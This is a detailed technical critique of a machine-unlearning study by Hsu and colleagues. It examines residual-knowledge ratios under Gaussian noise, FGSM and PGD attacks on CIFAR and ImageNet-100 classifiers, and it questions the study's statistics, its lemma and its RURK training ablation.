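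The ImageNet-100 comparison is harder to interpret because the reference model was weaker than the models under test. The retrained reference model labelled 68.4% of test images correctly, compared with 74.4% for GD and 75.2% for RURK. GD's higher forget accuracy (93.7%, against 87.4% for the retrained model) could therefore come from memory of the deleted images or from being a better classifier. Hsu and colleagues attribute it to memory. They also write that SSD does not fully suppress the parts of the network related to the forget set, but SSD labelled only about 10% of the forgotten images correctly, far fewer than the retrained model.

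Measuring the same ratio around test images of the deleted class, which neither network trained on, would help separate the two explanations. If the unlearned model leads by as much around those images as around the forgotten ones, it is better at the class in general. Hsu and colleagues don't report these figures for any of the three collections.

### The counts behind the ratio

For some methods, the appendix lists the share of noisy copies that each model mislabels. Dividing one model's share of correct labels by the other's gives the pooled ratio for the whole forget set.

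| Collection and model | τ = 0 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | 0.0188 | 0.0314 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 1.11 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.18 | 1.14 |
| CIFAR-10, RURK | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, NGD | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Small CIFAR-5, original | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.26 |
| Small CIFAR-5, NTK | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| Small CIFAR-5, Fisher | 1.05 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
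| Small CIFAR-5, RURK | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

(Fisher adds noise directly to the weights, with the least noise on those that matter most to the retain set.)

At τ = 0.0314 on CIFAR-10, for example, the original model was right on 83.4% of copies and the retrained model on 73.3%, a ratio of 1.14. RURK was right on 38.1%, a ratio of 0.52 to the retrained model.

Ratios above 1 look small because the retrained model also recognises most of the forgotten airplanes. If it is right on 89.8% of them, as it was without noise, no model's ratio can exceed 1/0.898 = 1.11. The original model reaches this maximum, so a ratio of 1.11 means complete retention. Ratios can fall much further below 1 than they can rise above it.

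On small CIFAR-5 without noise, the original model's accuracy on the forgotten images was 13 percentage points higher than the retrained model's, and NTK's was 6 points higher. With noise at τ = 0.0314, the differences were 17.6 and 10.0 points. NTK thus kept about half of the original model's advantage at both noise levels.

NTK's disagreements with the retrained model were also one-sided. The two disagreed on 12.9% of copies at τ = 0.0314. Because NTK was 10 points more accurate, it must have been right where the retrained model was wrong on between 10.0% and 11.4% of copies, and the reverse can have happened on at most 1.4%. If two equally capable networks differed only by chance, each would be right about equally often when they disagreed. This imbalance is the best evidence of leftover information in the noise experiments, although a linearised network might tolerate noise better around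 every airplane, forgotten or not.

By contrast, NGD's collapse is more likely to reflect a general weakness against noise than successful forgetting, although the ratio cannot distinguish the two. At τ = 0.0314, it classified only 9% of the noisy copies correctly, about the rate expected from random guessing among ten labels. The method never targets the forgotten airplanes, and it kept training on the 2,000 that remained.

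Hsu and colleagues describe their graphs as showing that RURK suppresses residual knowledge more strongly than NGD at noise levels above 0.01, but the pooled ratios are far lower for NGD. Different networks may explain part of the conflict. In the main results, NGD mislabelled an average of 10.67% of the unaltered forgotten images over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points. Three runs with that mean and standard deviation cannot include the 13.6% reported in the appendix. The same is true of RURK on both CIFAR collections. The appendix figures therefore come from additional networks, apparently one per method.

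### Counting the images above 1

An average can hide images that remain exposed, so Hsu and colleagues also counted the forgotten images whose own ratio exceeded 1. For NTK on small CIFAR-5, the share was 11% at τ = 0.013 and 48% at τ = 0.031. For NGD on CIFAR-10, it peaked at 9.3% (186 airplanes) at τ = 0.019 and fell to 6.95% (139 airplanes) at τ = 0.031. One would expect this decline from a model that recognises almost nothing under strong noise. NGD still did better than the retrained model on those 139 airplanes, although its pooled ratio was only about 0.12.

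The margins of error printed with these percentages are misleading. The 8.5% for NGD at τ = 0.013 has a margin of 2.79 points, which is the standard error for a sample of 100 images. The standard error for 2,000 images would be 0.62 points. Neither number includes the variation between training runs, which may be much larger.

A more serious difficulty is that the ratio is undefined for images that the retrained model never recognises. If the unlearned model does recognise them, these images are the clearest cases of residual knowledge. In the abstract of their workshop paper, Hsu and colleagues describe residual knowledge as knowledge near a forgotten image "which a re-trained model does not recognize at all", but they state no rule for handling such images.

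The published counts suggest that these images dropped out. Without noise, all 100 copies are identical to the original photograph, so each model is right on all of them or none, and a ratio above 1 can only be 100/0. The reported share of images with a ratio above 1 is 0% for both NTK and NGD. Yet NTK labelled 93 of the 100 small CIFAR-5 images correctly and the retrained model labelled 87 correctly, so NTK alone was right on at least six. The two models disagreed on nine images in all, so the number is six or seven.

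A similar calculation works for NGD, if the different tables describe the same networks. Of the 2,000 forgotten airplanes, the retrained model mislabelled 204 and NGD 272, and they disagreed on 368. Let n be the number that only NGD got right. Both models were then wrong on 204 − n, and only the retrained model was right on 68 + n. Even if they gave different wrong labels to every image that both got wrong, the disagreements would number at most

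n + (68 + n) + (204 − n) = 272 + n.

There were 368, so n is at least 96. NGD alone therefore recognised at least 4.8% of the airplanes at a setting where the reported share is zero.

The problem continues at low noise. At τ = 0.003, NTK's lead over the retrained model was 6.2 percentage points. Each of the 100 images can contribute at most one point, so at least seven must have had a ratio above 1, but the paper reports only three. Part of the rise with τ may therefore be an artefact, because a difficult image gets a finite ratio and enters the count once noise makes the retrained model label even one copy of it correctly.

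In class unlearning, the retrained model normally never recognises the forgotten images, so the ratio would require dividing by zero. Hsu and colleagues still plot ratios for small CIFAR-5 and report that RURK suppresses residual knowledge better than EU-k. Without noise, however, EU-k gave none of the deleted airplanes their old label, while RURK gave it to 13%. A simple alternative that avoids the division would be the share of noisy copies that the unlearned model labels correctly and the retrained model does not.

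### How far apart two retrained models would be

The share of images above 1 means little without a baseline. If two networks are equally good but differ by at least one copy in 100 on nearly every image, each will lead on about half of the images, and the share above 1 will be close to 50%. NTK's 48% at τ = 0.031 is no higher than that. The evidence for leftover information is the size of NTK's lead, which the share does not measure.

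The average ratio is also biased upwards. Suppose one network is right on 90 copies of one image and 30 of another, while a second network is right on 30 and 90, respectively. The ratios are 3 and 1/3, and their mean is 1.67. Swapping the networks gives the same mean, so each appears to have residual knowledge relative to the other. The expected mean ratio for two independently retrained models is above 1, and it rises as the models differ more.

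Hsu and colleagues had no second retrained model to measure this effect with, but it can be roughly estimated for disagreement. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks, including ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, on the same images but with different random starting weights or a different order of the data. On unseen images, the error rate of one network was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the rate at which the two disagreed.

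The retrained CIFAR-10 model did not see the forgotten airplanes in training. It mislabelled 10.2% of them without noise and 26.7% of their noisy copies at τ = 0.0314. If the same relation holds, two retrained models would disagree on about 8% to 10% of the unaltered images and 21% to 27% of the noisy copies. The original model, before any unlearning, disagreed with the retrained one on 10.2% and 25.9%, so by this measure it was no further from the retrained model than a second retrained model might be.

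This is only a guide, because the relation Jiang and colleagues found is an average over all classes and held for some kinds of altered data but not others. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, add that the relation depends on well-calibrated probabilities, and that this condition can fail as disagreement rises, as it may under strong noise.

Other evaluations of unlearning use more than one reference model. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, trained ten ResNet-18 networks without the deleted class, using different random seeds, and kept another retrained network as a control. They compared the networks' internal representations of the images on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. On the deleted class of CIFAR-10, the control's average similarity to the ten was only 0.80. SSD scored 0.60 and SCRUB 0.52, although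 both had a forget accuracy of zero. Without the control, a score of 0.80 might have looked like incomplete forgetting. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), the report on a NeurIPS competition, also describes comparing many unlearned models with many retrained ones, separately for each example.

The noise experiment could follow the same plan. With ten retrained models, one could calculate the ratio for each pair and check whether an unlearned model's ratio falls outside that range. Each additional retrained model would require a full training run.

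Three trials per method are also few. In *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) deleted whole classes from ResNet-18 networks trained with 75 different seeds. For most methods, the original training seed mattered more than the randomness in unlearning. For a version of SSD that they corrected to be deterministic, the average variance in forget accuracy corresponds to a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. *SUPREME* (2026) tested random deletion of individual images from a vision transformer, and the gap in forget-set accuracy between SSD and retraining had a standard deviation of 38 points over ten seeds. The standard deviation of 0.8 points that Hsu and colleagues report for SSD's forget accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore deserves little confidence. On ImageNet-100 they report 13.9 points.

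### From the ratio to disagreement

Hsu and colleagues justify the ratio partly as a stand-in for disagreement, which is harder to control when there are many labels. Their Lemma A.4 connects the two. Let r be the residual knowledge around an image and p the share of copies that the retrained model labels correctly. The lemma states that

r·p·(1 − p) ≤ disagreement ≤ 1 − r·p².

To get the probability that m gives the right label and a does not, the proof multiplies the two separate probabilities. This is valid only if the models' answers are independent. They are not, because both models receive the same copies, and a copy that is hard for one is usually hard for the other.

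The lemma fails when m = a, where a model is compared with itself. With r = 1 and p = 0.6, it requires the minimum disagreement of 24% mentioned earlier, but a model never disagrees with itself, and the paper's disagreement table accordingly has a row of zeros for the retrained model. The upper limit is also wrong, because it is 64% for the same values, while the two models in the earlier example could disagree on 80% of copies.

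The measurements also contradict the argument. The proof doesn't require all copies to come from one photograph, so it should also apply to the pooled copies of all forgotten airplanes. For RURK on small CIFAR-5 at τ = 0.0063, it implies disagreement on at least 10.7% of these copies, but the measured figure is 4.0%.

Limits that do not assume independence are easy to derive. Two models must disagree at least as often as their shares of correct labels differ, and they must agree whenever both are right. This gives

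|r − 1|·p ≤ disagreement ≤ 2 − (1 + r)·p,

with 1 as the maximum in any case. At r = 1, disagreement can lie anywhere between zero and 2(1 − p), or 1 if that is smaller. A ratio of 1 guarantees close agreement only when the retrained model is right on almost every copy. For the CIFAR-10 model at τ = 0.0314, where p is 0.733, a ratio of exactly 1 would permit disagreement on up to 53% of copies.

### Forgetting too much

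RURK lowered the ratio, but it also moved the model away from the retrained one. At τ = 0.0314 on CIFAR-10, RURK disagreed with the retrained model on 53% of noisy copies, compared with 26% for the original model and 80% for NGD. The retrained model was right and RURK wrong on at least 35% of copies, while only RURK was right on at most 9%. The original model was right where the retrained model was wrong on at least 10%.

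On CIFAR-10, the original model disagreed with the retrained model less often than RURK did at every noise level. Without noise, disagreement was 10% for the original model and 15% for RURK. Hsu and colleagues' statement that RURK has the lowest disagreement under small perturbations holds only for small CIFAR-5, up to a τ of about 0.016. For comparison, *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) reports disagreement of roughly 7% to 15% between unlearned and retrained models on unaltered images that the original network had strongly memorised.

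Hsu and colleagues see the higher disagreement as a natural trade-off, because they designed RURK to control residual knowledge. Their greater tolerance for ratios below 1 is reasonable if the danger is that a face-payment system will still accept someone who opted out, but less reassuring if the aim is to hide whose data was deleted.

Excessive forgetting can reveal the deleted data, a problem researchers call the Streisand effect. For membership inference attacks on image classifiers, *Boundary Unlearning* (2023) aims for an attack success rate close to that of the retrained model and treats a rate near zero as a warning sign. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, where stock refusals or extreme drops in the probability of a text can identify that text as part of the forget set.

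Gaussian noise would make such a test easy for an outsider to run. Someone who suspects that a company deleted a certain airplane photograph could submit noisy copies of it and of similar photographs, then compare how often the model classifies each as "airplane". The attacker would not need a retrained model. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the perturbation size at which a model recognises a forgotten image again could help a membership inference attack.

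The paper does not report how often RURK recognises noisy copies of airplanes it was not meant to forget, so it is unclear whether the test would work against RURK. At τ = 0.0314, RURK recognised 38% of the noisy copies of forgotten airplanes. The test could pick out the forgotten airplanes if the rate for other airplanes were about 70%, but not if it were also 38%. In the second case, the model would have become less reliable on the whole airplane class, including images it was not meant to forget.

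## FGSM and PGD around the same forgotten images

Hsu and colleagues repeated their noise measurements with FGSM and PGD-10, running each attack 100 times on every forgotten photograph. They published the results as curves with a short commentary, but did not give counts like those they reported for Gaussian noise.

On small CIFAR-5, they report, most methods had residual knowledge ratios above 1 under both noise and FGSM. PGD-10, though a stronger attack, exposed fewer methods. Only NTK, NGD and SCRUB still had ratios above 1, while six other methods stayed near 1.

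The table compares these results with each network's accuracy on unaltered images, averaged over three runs. The retrained model correctly labelled 91.7% of the forgotten images and 94.8% of the test images.

| Method | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy | Residual knowledge under PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | 98.7% | 94.7% | Above 1 |
| NGD | 95.3% | 89.3% | Above 1 |
| NTK | 93.0% | 95.4% | Above 1 |
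| CF-k | 99.7% | 94.7% | Near 1 |
| SSD | 86.7% | 89.4% | 1 throughout |
| EU-k | 80.0% | 76.3% | Near 1 |
| GD | 77.3% | 76.8% | Near 1 |
| NegGrad+ | 75.0% | 89.8% | Near 1 |
| GA | 59.3% | 86.4% | Near 1 |
| RURK | 94.3% | 93.8% | Below 1, then near 1 |

CF-k still recognised almost every forgotten image, as the original model did, so it had forgotten practically nothing. Yet its ratio under PGD was near 1, which means that a ratio near 1 does not show that forgetting succeeded.

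GA has the opposite problem, as it recognised far fewer forgotten images than the retrained model. At a perturbation size of zero, every probe returns the original photograph, so GA's curve should start at about 59.3/91.7 = 0.65. Hsu and colleagues' description of GA as near 1 "across varying values" of τ cannot hold for the smallest perturbations.

Apart from CF-k and RURK, the PGD results follow the forget accuracy. The three methods above 1 recognised more of the unaltered images than the retrained model did, and the other five recognised fewer. Forget accuracy alone, which requires no attack, would have divided the methods in nearly the same way.

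The statement about noise and FGSM is also hard to reconcile with the accuracies. Of the eleven methods besides RURK that Hsu and colleagues tested on small CIFAR-5, seven recognised fewer forgotten images than the retrained model, so their ratios should start below 1. For most methods to end up above 1, some must have overtaken the retrained model as the perturbations grew, or a few images with very high ratios must have raised the average.

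### Attacking one network and testing two

The procedure for one forgotten airplane, if "targeted" has its usual meaning, is as follows:

1. Choose a random wrong label, such as "cat".
2. Use the gradients of the unlearned model m to change the image so that m is more likely to label it "cat".
3. Give the changed image to m and record whether the label is still "airplane".
4. Give the same image to the retrained model a and record its label.
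5. Repeat this 100 times and divide m's number of correct labels by a's.

Residual knowledge is defined using copies drawn at random from the neighbourhood of the image, independently of both networks. An attack instead selects copies that are especially difficult for m, so the noise and PGD curves describe different sets of images even at the same perturbation size.

Suppose m and a know the same amount about the airplane and both label the original correctly. If the experimenter designs the attack against m, m might label 20 of 100 attacked copies correctly and a might label 50, because the attack works less well on a network it was not designed for. The ratio is 20/50 = 0.4. If the experimenter attacks a instead, the counts swap and the ratio is 50/20 = 2.5. The first ratio suggests excessive forgetting and the second suggests leftover information, although both come from the same pair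 of networks.

Hsu and colleagues ran only the first version. Running both versions and taking the geometric mean would remove the imbalance in this example, since √(0.4 × 2.5) = 1. Their Proposition 1 is more balanced than the experiment because it compares an image made against m with one made against a.

With a one-sided attack, 1 is also the wrong reference value. If a second retrained network replaced m and was attacked directly, its ratio would usually be below 1. If that ratio were 0.4, an unlearned model with a ratio of 0.7 would be suspect, even though it is also below 1.

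### Transfer between the networks

Adversarial images made for one network tend to fool others, which researchers call *transfer*. It happens because networks that learn similar tasks from similar data tend to have similar gradients, so a change that makes "airplane" less likely in one often does the same in another. The attacker does not need access to the second network. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* describes how to increase transfer by strengthening a perturbation's effect on one chosen layer of the first network.

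The attack lowers the denominator of residual knowledge whenever a gives any label other than "airplane", whether or not that label is "cat".

The two linear classifiers used earlier show how transfer affects the ratio. When the correlation between their weights is 0.9, an FGSM attack on m lowers m's score by about 24.5ε and a's by about 22ε. If both start with a score of 0.2, the outcome depends on ε:

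- Below 0.0082, both models are right and the ratio is 1.
- Between 0.0082 and 0.0091, only a is right and the ratio is 0.
- Above 0.0091, both are wrong and the ratio is 0/0.

With a correlation of 0.5, a stays correct until ε reaches 0.0163. The range in which the ratio is 0 becomes nine times as wide, although neither model has retained any more or less information about the airplane than before.

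m stays correct at larger perturbations than a only if its starting score exceeds a's by enough to offset the imbalance. In this example, m's starting score must be more than 11% higher than a's at a correlation of 0.9, and more than double a's at 0.5. A smaller lead, though real, would not push the ratio above 1 at any perturbation size.

A ratio above 1 is therefore stronger evidence under an attack on m than under noise, because m was right more often despite being the target. So the results for NTK, NGD and SCRUB are worth taking seriously. They would mean less if PGD had failed to change these networks' labels, because the three already had ratios of 1.01, 1.04 and 1.08 on unaltered images. Each model's share of correct labels under attack would show whether PGD failed, but Hsu and colleagues did not publish those shares.

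### When both networks fail

PGD can leave too few correct labels for a useful comparison. *Adversarial Attacks for PyTorch*, which introduces the Torchattacks library, includes a small benchmark on 50 CIFAR-10 images. An ordinarily trained network labelled 34% of them correctly under FGSM but none under PGD. For two networks trained to resist attacks, accuracy was only four percentage points lower under PGD than under FGSM (44% against 48%, and 58% against 62%).

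The average then depends on how the experimenter treats ratios of 0/0. Consider 100 forgotten images with 100 copies each:

| Number of images | Copies m labels correctly | Copies a labels correctly | Ratio per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| 8 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 1 | 20 |

Leaving out the undefined images gives an average of 4.0. Counting each of them as 1 gives 1.3. Pooling the copies gives 40 correct labels for m and 42 for a, a ratio of 0.95. The same data can therefore suggest severe, slight or no residual knowledge.

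Hsu and colleagues do not say how they treated a ratio of 0/0. If they counted it as 1, a ratio near 1 under PGD may mean only that both networks had stopped recognising the images. This would explain how CF-k, which forgot almost nothing, and GA, which forgot far too much, could get similar results.

It is also the most likely explanation for SSD, whose ratio was 1 at every perturbation size. Hsu and colleagues write in their definition that a ratio of 1 "can only occur when m = a", but SSD's lower accuracies show that it was not the retrained model. Two different networks are unlikely to tie exactly at every size unless both get every copy wrong or both get every copy right.

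This explanation requires strong transfer, which is plausible on small CIFAR-5 because the original and retrained models started from the same pre-trained network. Hsu and colleagues then trained the original for 25 more epochs (passes through the data) on small CIFAR-5 and the retrained model for 100 epochs on the retain set. The unlearning methods started from the original, so m and a probably still had much in common.

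An experimenter could avoid the division by zero by measuring how large a perturbation each network withstands. This would mean attacking m and a separately, increasing the perturbation size until each gives a wrong label, and comparing the two sizes. Unlike a ratio of correct labels at a fixed size, this comparison would still work for images on which both networks eventually fail.

### The label behind a targeted attack

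The formula that Hsu and colleagues print for their targeted attacks would drive m away from the random wrong label w, whereas the targeted mode in Torchattacks drives m towards it. The library's default mode maximises the loss for whatever label the user supplies, so the description is compatible with more than one experiment:

| Setting in the library | Direction of the attack on m | What the ratio would measure |
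|---|---|---|
| Targeted mode with a wrong label | Towards that wrong label | Whether m keeps the correct label longer than a does |
| Default mode with a wrong label | Away from that wrong label | Mainly whether m already recognised the image |
| Default mode with the correct label | Away from the correct label | Whether m keeps the correct label longer than a does |

The second setting is the one that matches the printed formula. Its effect follows from the cross-entropy loss, which Hsu and colleagues used for training and the library uses for its attacks. If z_j is the network's score for label j, the loss for a wrong label w is

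ℓ(x, w) = log(Σ_j exp(z_j)) − z_w.

When "airplane" has by far the highest score, the logarithm is close to z_airplane, and the loss is approximately z_airplane − z_w. Maximising the loss therefore raises z_airplane relative to z_w. On an airplane image, an attack away from "cat" would usually increase the probability m assigns to "airplane".

Hsu and colleagues introduce the formula to find training images for RURK that m still recognises after a perturbation, and it is a reasonable substitute for minimising the loss on the correct label. It works poorly for images that m already mislabels. For example, if m labels an airplane "bird", an attack away from "cat" mainly strengthens "bird".

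The PGD results fit the first setting better. Both networks would eventually fail in that setting, and all six ratios could approach 1 if 0/0 counts as 1. In the second setting, m would keep most of its correct labels, and GA's ratio would stay well below 1 because GA already mislabelled 41% of the forgotten images. The first setting also matches the word "targeted" and the library's mode of that name. The third would produce curves similar to the first's but contradicts Hsu and colleagues' description.

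### Which attack produced the FGSM curves

The printed FGSM settings are also ambiguous. For FGSM, Hsu and colleagues give a call to the Torchattacks PGD function, with a step size of 2/255, a random start and a variable number of steps. The Torchattacks documentation lists a separate FGSM function whose only attack setting is ε. Hsu and colleagues may have printed a PGD call under the wrong name, or run PGD with a single step and called it FGSM.

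Hsu and colleagues treat FGSM and one-step PGD as separate attacks in their experiments on training RURK, and report different results for each. So they probably used the real FGSM function there, and perhaps for the curves as well.

The difference matters more at large perturbation sizes. FGSM moves each pixel value by the full amount τ in the chosen direction. PGD-1 starts at a random point and then moves only 2/255. Ignoring the limits of the pixel range, its average movement in the chosen direction, as a share of FGSM's, is:

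| Perturbation size τ | Share of FGSM's movement |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 100% |
| 2/255 | 75% |
| 4/255 | 44% |
| 8/255 | 23% |

At ε = 1/255, the step is at least as long as the whole allowed range, so the projection removes the random start and PGD-1 is identical to FGSM. At 8/255, PGD-1 would shift the linear classifier's score by 0.18, compared with 0.77 for FGSM. The random start would typically contribute only about 0.01. PGD-1 is therefore a weak directed attack, comparable to FGSM with ε = 0.007, rather than a form of noise.

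With the FGSM function in Torchattacks, which has no random start, 100 runs on a small CIFAR-5 photograph would give at most four distinct images, one for each wrong label, and so would be no more precise than four runs.

Hsu and colleagues report average FGSM ratios above 1 for most methods. If each photograph had one target and the attack had no random start, all 100 copies would be identical. Each network would then be right on all of them or none, so every defined ratio would be 0 or 1 and their average could not exceed 1. Either the targets changed between runs, the attack had a random start, or the average somehow included the undefined ratios.

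PGD's random start produces 100 different images, but they may not be 100 independent pieces of evidence, because runs from different starting points tend to end with very similar losses. For a given target, the copies of a photograph are therefore likely either to mostly fool m or to mostly fail. Noise produces more varied outcomes near a decision boundary, where some copies fall on each side.

### RURK under PGD

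Hsu and colleagues describe RURK's behaviour under PGD in three ways. On small CIFAR-5, the ratio is below 1 for small perturbations and close to 1 for larger ones, while on CIFAR-10 it is close to 1 for small perturbations and falls below 1 as they grow. In another experiment on small CIFAR-5, they write that PGD "can still uncover residual knowledge at low τ values" in RURK models.

Differences in how well attacks transfer from m to a could explain the first two descriptions. On small CIFAR-5, m and a share a starting network. An attack on m may fool m slightly before it fools a, which lowers the ratio, and then fool both, which returns the ratio to 1 if 0/0 counts as 1. On CIFAR-10, Hsu and colleagues trained the original and retrained models separately from scratch. An attack on m should transfer less well there, so a could still classify many copies correctly after m fails. Both curves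 would then be weak evidence of how well RURK forgets.

The third description comes from an experiment in which Hsu and colleagues varied the size of the perturbations used to train RURK, also written τ. When trained with τ at 0 or 0.01, RURK still labelled all of the forgotten images correctly, as the original model did. So if "low τ values" refers to the training, PGD was not needed to find the problem. PGD became much less effective at τ = 0.1, which Hsu and colleagues interpret as better robustness. But that version of RURK labelled only 70% of the forgotten images correctly without any attack, and its test accuracy fell to 88%.

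If "low τ values" instead refers to the size of the attack, the statement conflicts with the first description, in which RURK's ratio is below 1 for small perturbations.

Hsu and colleagues also applied all three probes to RURK and NGD on VGG-11, a different network design. They report lower and more stable residual knowledge for RURK and conclude that it effectively removes information about the forget set. But the retrained VGG-11 recognised 85% of the unaltered forgotten images, while RURK recognised 93% and NGD 97%. The pooled ratio before any perturbation was already 1.09 for RURK and 1.14 for NGD, compared with 1.18 for the original model, so RURK had removed only about half of the original model's lead over the retrained one.

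The FGSM and PGD curves for class unlearning on small CIFAR-5 have the same zero-denominator problem as the noise curves, because an attack towards a wrong label should not make the retrained model start recognising airplanes.

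## The three attacks as tools for removing what is left

The perturbations that test an unlearned model can also help train one. RURK adds perturbed copies of the forgotten images to the training data and penalises the network for recognising them. Hsu and colleagues made those copies with noise, FGSM and PGD, and concluded that the gradient attacks work better than noise.

### How RURK trains

RURK starts from the original model and continues training for an epoch or two to minimise

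mean of ℓ(x, y) over the retain set − λ · mean of ℓ(x′, y) over the forget set,

where x′ is a perturbed copy of a forgotten image x. The first term keeps the network accurate on the remaining data. Because of the minus sign, training raises the loss on the correct label of the perturbed copies, and λ sets the strength of this penalty.

Without the retrained model, RURK cannot be set to target a residual knowledge of exactly 1, so it only lowers the numerator of the ratio. Nothing in the loss stops this decrease when m reaches the retrained model's rate, which helps to explain why RURK's ratio fell to 0.52 on CIFAR-10.

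Hsu and colleagues would ideally choose x′ from a "vulnerable" set, the images within τ of x that m still labels correctly. Finding such images means lowering ℓ(x′, y) while staying within τ, whereas the usual attack raises it. Since the network changes with every update, the search must run again for each batch. To save time, they treat every nearby image as vulnerable and make a single copy of x with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.03.

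The shortcut makes little difference at first, because most draws belong to the vulnerable set anyway. On small CIFAR-5, the original model recognised about 86% of noisy copies of this size. Later in training, RURK also penalises copies that the network has already stopped recognising. Drawing two, three or four copies per image brought no improvement over one.

Noise also strengthens the penalty. If the network gives the correct label a probability p, the cross-entropy loss pushes that label's score with a force proportional to 1 − p. The original model is almost certain about its training images, so the force on an unaltered photograph is close to zero, which would explain why RURK forgot nothing when trained with τ = 0. Noise lowers p for some copies, which increases the force on them. The loss has no upper limit, so the penalty can become too strong. At λ = 0.10, RURK mislabelled 77%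 of the forgotten airplanes, and its test accuracy fell to 77%.

The algorithm in the appendix also has a term that raises the loss on the unaltered forgotten images. On small CIFAR-5 both penalties have a weight of 0.03. On CIFAR-10 the unaltered images keep that weight, but the perturbed copies get only 0.00045, about 67 times less, so it is unclear how much the copies contributed there. RURK leaves less residual knowledge than NegGrad+, which penalises only unaltered images, and Hsu and colleagues take this as validation of the perturbed term. But their listed settings for NegGrad+ also include a different weight on the unaltered images (0.001) and one epoch instead of two. A CIFAR-10 run of RURK with the perturbed term switched off would show how much the copies contributed, but they report none.

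They also argue that RURK's loss is compatible with a mathematical certificate if training adds random noise to each weight update. The networks they tested were trained without this noise, so the certificate does not cover them. They add that a larger τ weakens the certificate because the loss on the copies rises with τ. That is plausible for random copies, but the loss on the most recognisable copy can only stay the same or fall as a larger τ widens the search.

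### Five ways of making the copies

Hsu and colleagues compared the attacks on small CIFAR-5 with τ = 0.03, λ = 0.03, one copy per image and three runs. They summarised each version by its *average gap*, the mean absolute difference from the retrained model in retain accuracy, forget accuracy, test accuracy and a membership score. The membership score is the percentage of forgotten images that a membership inference attack classifies as unseen.

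| Copies made with | Forgotten images mislabelled | Test accuracy | Membership score | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 5.67% | 93.83% | 33.33 ± 12.26 | 2.60 |
| FGSM | 4.33% | 94.17% | 28.67 ± 11.79 | 1.64 |
| PGD-1 | 12.33% | 92.53% | 46.67 ± 14.61 | 6.77 |
| PGD-5 | 2.00% | 94.07% | 27.33 ± 13.67 | 1.88 |
| PGD-10 | 0.67% | 94.57% | 20.00 ± 11.31 | 3.73 |
| *Retrained model* | 8.33% | 94.80% | 27.00 ± 5.66 | 0 |
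| *Original model* | 0.00% | 95.37% | 4.67 ± 3.30 | 7.82 |

They conclude that targeted attacks are "more effective than untargeted ones like Gaussian noise in eliminating residual knowledge", but make unlearning take longer. Their main evidence is the membership score, on which FGSM came within 1.7 points of the retrained model, PGD-5 within 0.4 and noise within 6.3. FGSM and PGD-5 also had smaller average gaps than noise and slightly higher test accuracy, so the improvement did not come from damaging the network. RURK's design gives another reason to expect this result, since a search can find copies that the network still recognises and that a random draw may miss. They nevertheless chose noise for their main experiments because it is faster.

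### Does the table support the claim?

The claim is about removing residual knowledge, not detecting it, and a perturbation that is useful for training is not necessarily a good test. The ablation does not measure residual knowledge, because all four of its measures use unaltered images. Hsu and colleagues plotted the ratio for different training values of τ, but not for the versions trained with FGSM or PGD.

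From best to worst, the ranking is FGSM, PGD-5, noise, PGD-10, PGD-1, which does not follow the strength of the attack. The four gradient versions have a mean gap of 3.5, compared with 2.60 for noise.

FGSM's lead over noise comes entirely from the membership score. Without that score, noise ranks first with the smallest mean difference across the other three measures, at 1.36, compared with 1.63 for FGSM and 2.39 for PGD-5. The membership scores of noise and FGSM differ by 4.7 points, and each has a standard deviation of about 12.

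These averages are close to the retrained mean of 27 only because runs above and below it cancel out. There are 100 forgotten images, so each run's score is a whole number. The only three whole numbers with PGD-5's mean and standard deviation are 37, 37 and 8, and for FGSM they are 37, 37 and 12. All six runs were therefore at least ten points from the retrained mean.

In both rows, two of the three runs have the same score. All the standard deviations in the ablation calculated from counts of forgotten images fit this pattern, which would be very unlikely if the three runs were independent. The comparison may therefore rest on only two distinct runs per row.

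The noise version came closer to the retrained model than the FGSM and PGD versions did on re-learning time, the opposite of the membership score result. Hsu and colleagues measured how many epochs of training each network needed to regain the forgotten images. The retrained model needed 3.33 epochs, the noise version 2.00, and the FGSM, PGD-5 and PGD-10 versions 1.00 each. The evidence is weak, though, because the version trained on four noisy copies per image also needed only 1.00.

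All five versions used the same penalty weight λ, which was the best of the six that Hsu and colleagues tried with noise. Raising λ from 0.03 to 0.04 doubled the gap for noise to 5.26, a larger change than replacing noise with FGSM. The gradient attacks were not tuned separately, which favours noise, so they may be capable of better results than the table shows. A larger λ might improve PGD-10, which forgot too little, and a smaller one might help PGD-1, which forgot too much.

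### Why PGD-1 forgot the most and PGD-10 the least

Stronger gradient attacks caused less forgetting. The share of forgotten images that the network mislabelled fell from 12.33% with PGD-1 to 4.33% with FGSM, 2.00% with PGD-5 and 0.67% with PGD-10.

A change in the penalty probably explains this. For the gradient attacks, Hsu and colleagues choose a random wrong label, such as "cat", and reverse the sign of the penalty. Training then lowers the loss on "cat" instead of raising the loss on "airplane", so the network learns to call the perturbed airplane a cat. If the attack also pushes the copy towards "cat", as the library's targeted mode does, and succeeds, the network already calls the copy a cat and training has almost nothing to change.

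The size of the gradient on the "cat" score is proportional to 1 minus the probability of "cat". If PGD-10 has already raised that probability to 99%, the gradient is only 1% of its maximum size, and the network still labels the original photograph "airplane", as it did before unlearning.

PGD-1 moves the image only about a quarter as far towards "cat" as FGSM does. Most of its movement comes from the random start, so the network will usually still classify the image as an airplane. Training the network to label it "cat" contradicts what it has learned, so the training signal is close to its maximum and the change spreads to the original photograph. The change probably affects other images too, since PGD-1 also led to the lowest test accuracy of the five. The network already labels more of FGSM's copies "cat", so FGSM causes less forgetting than PGD-1.

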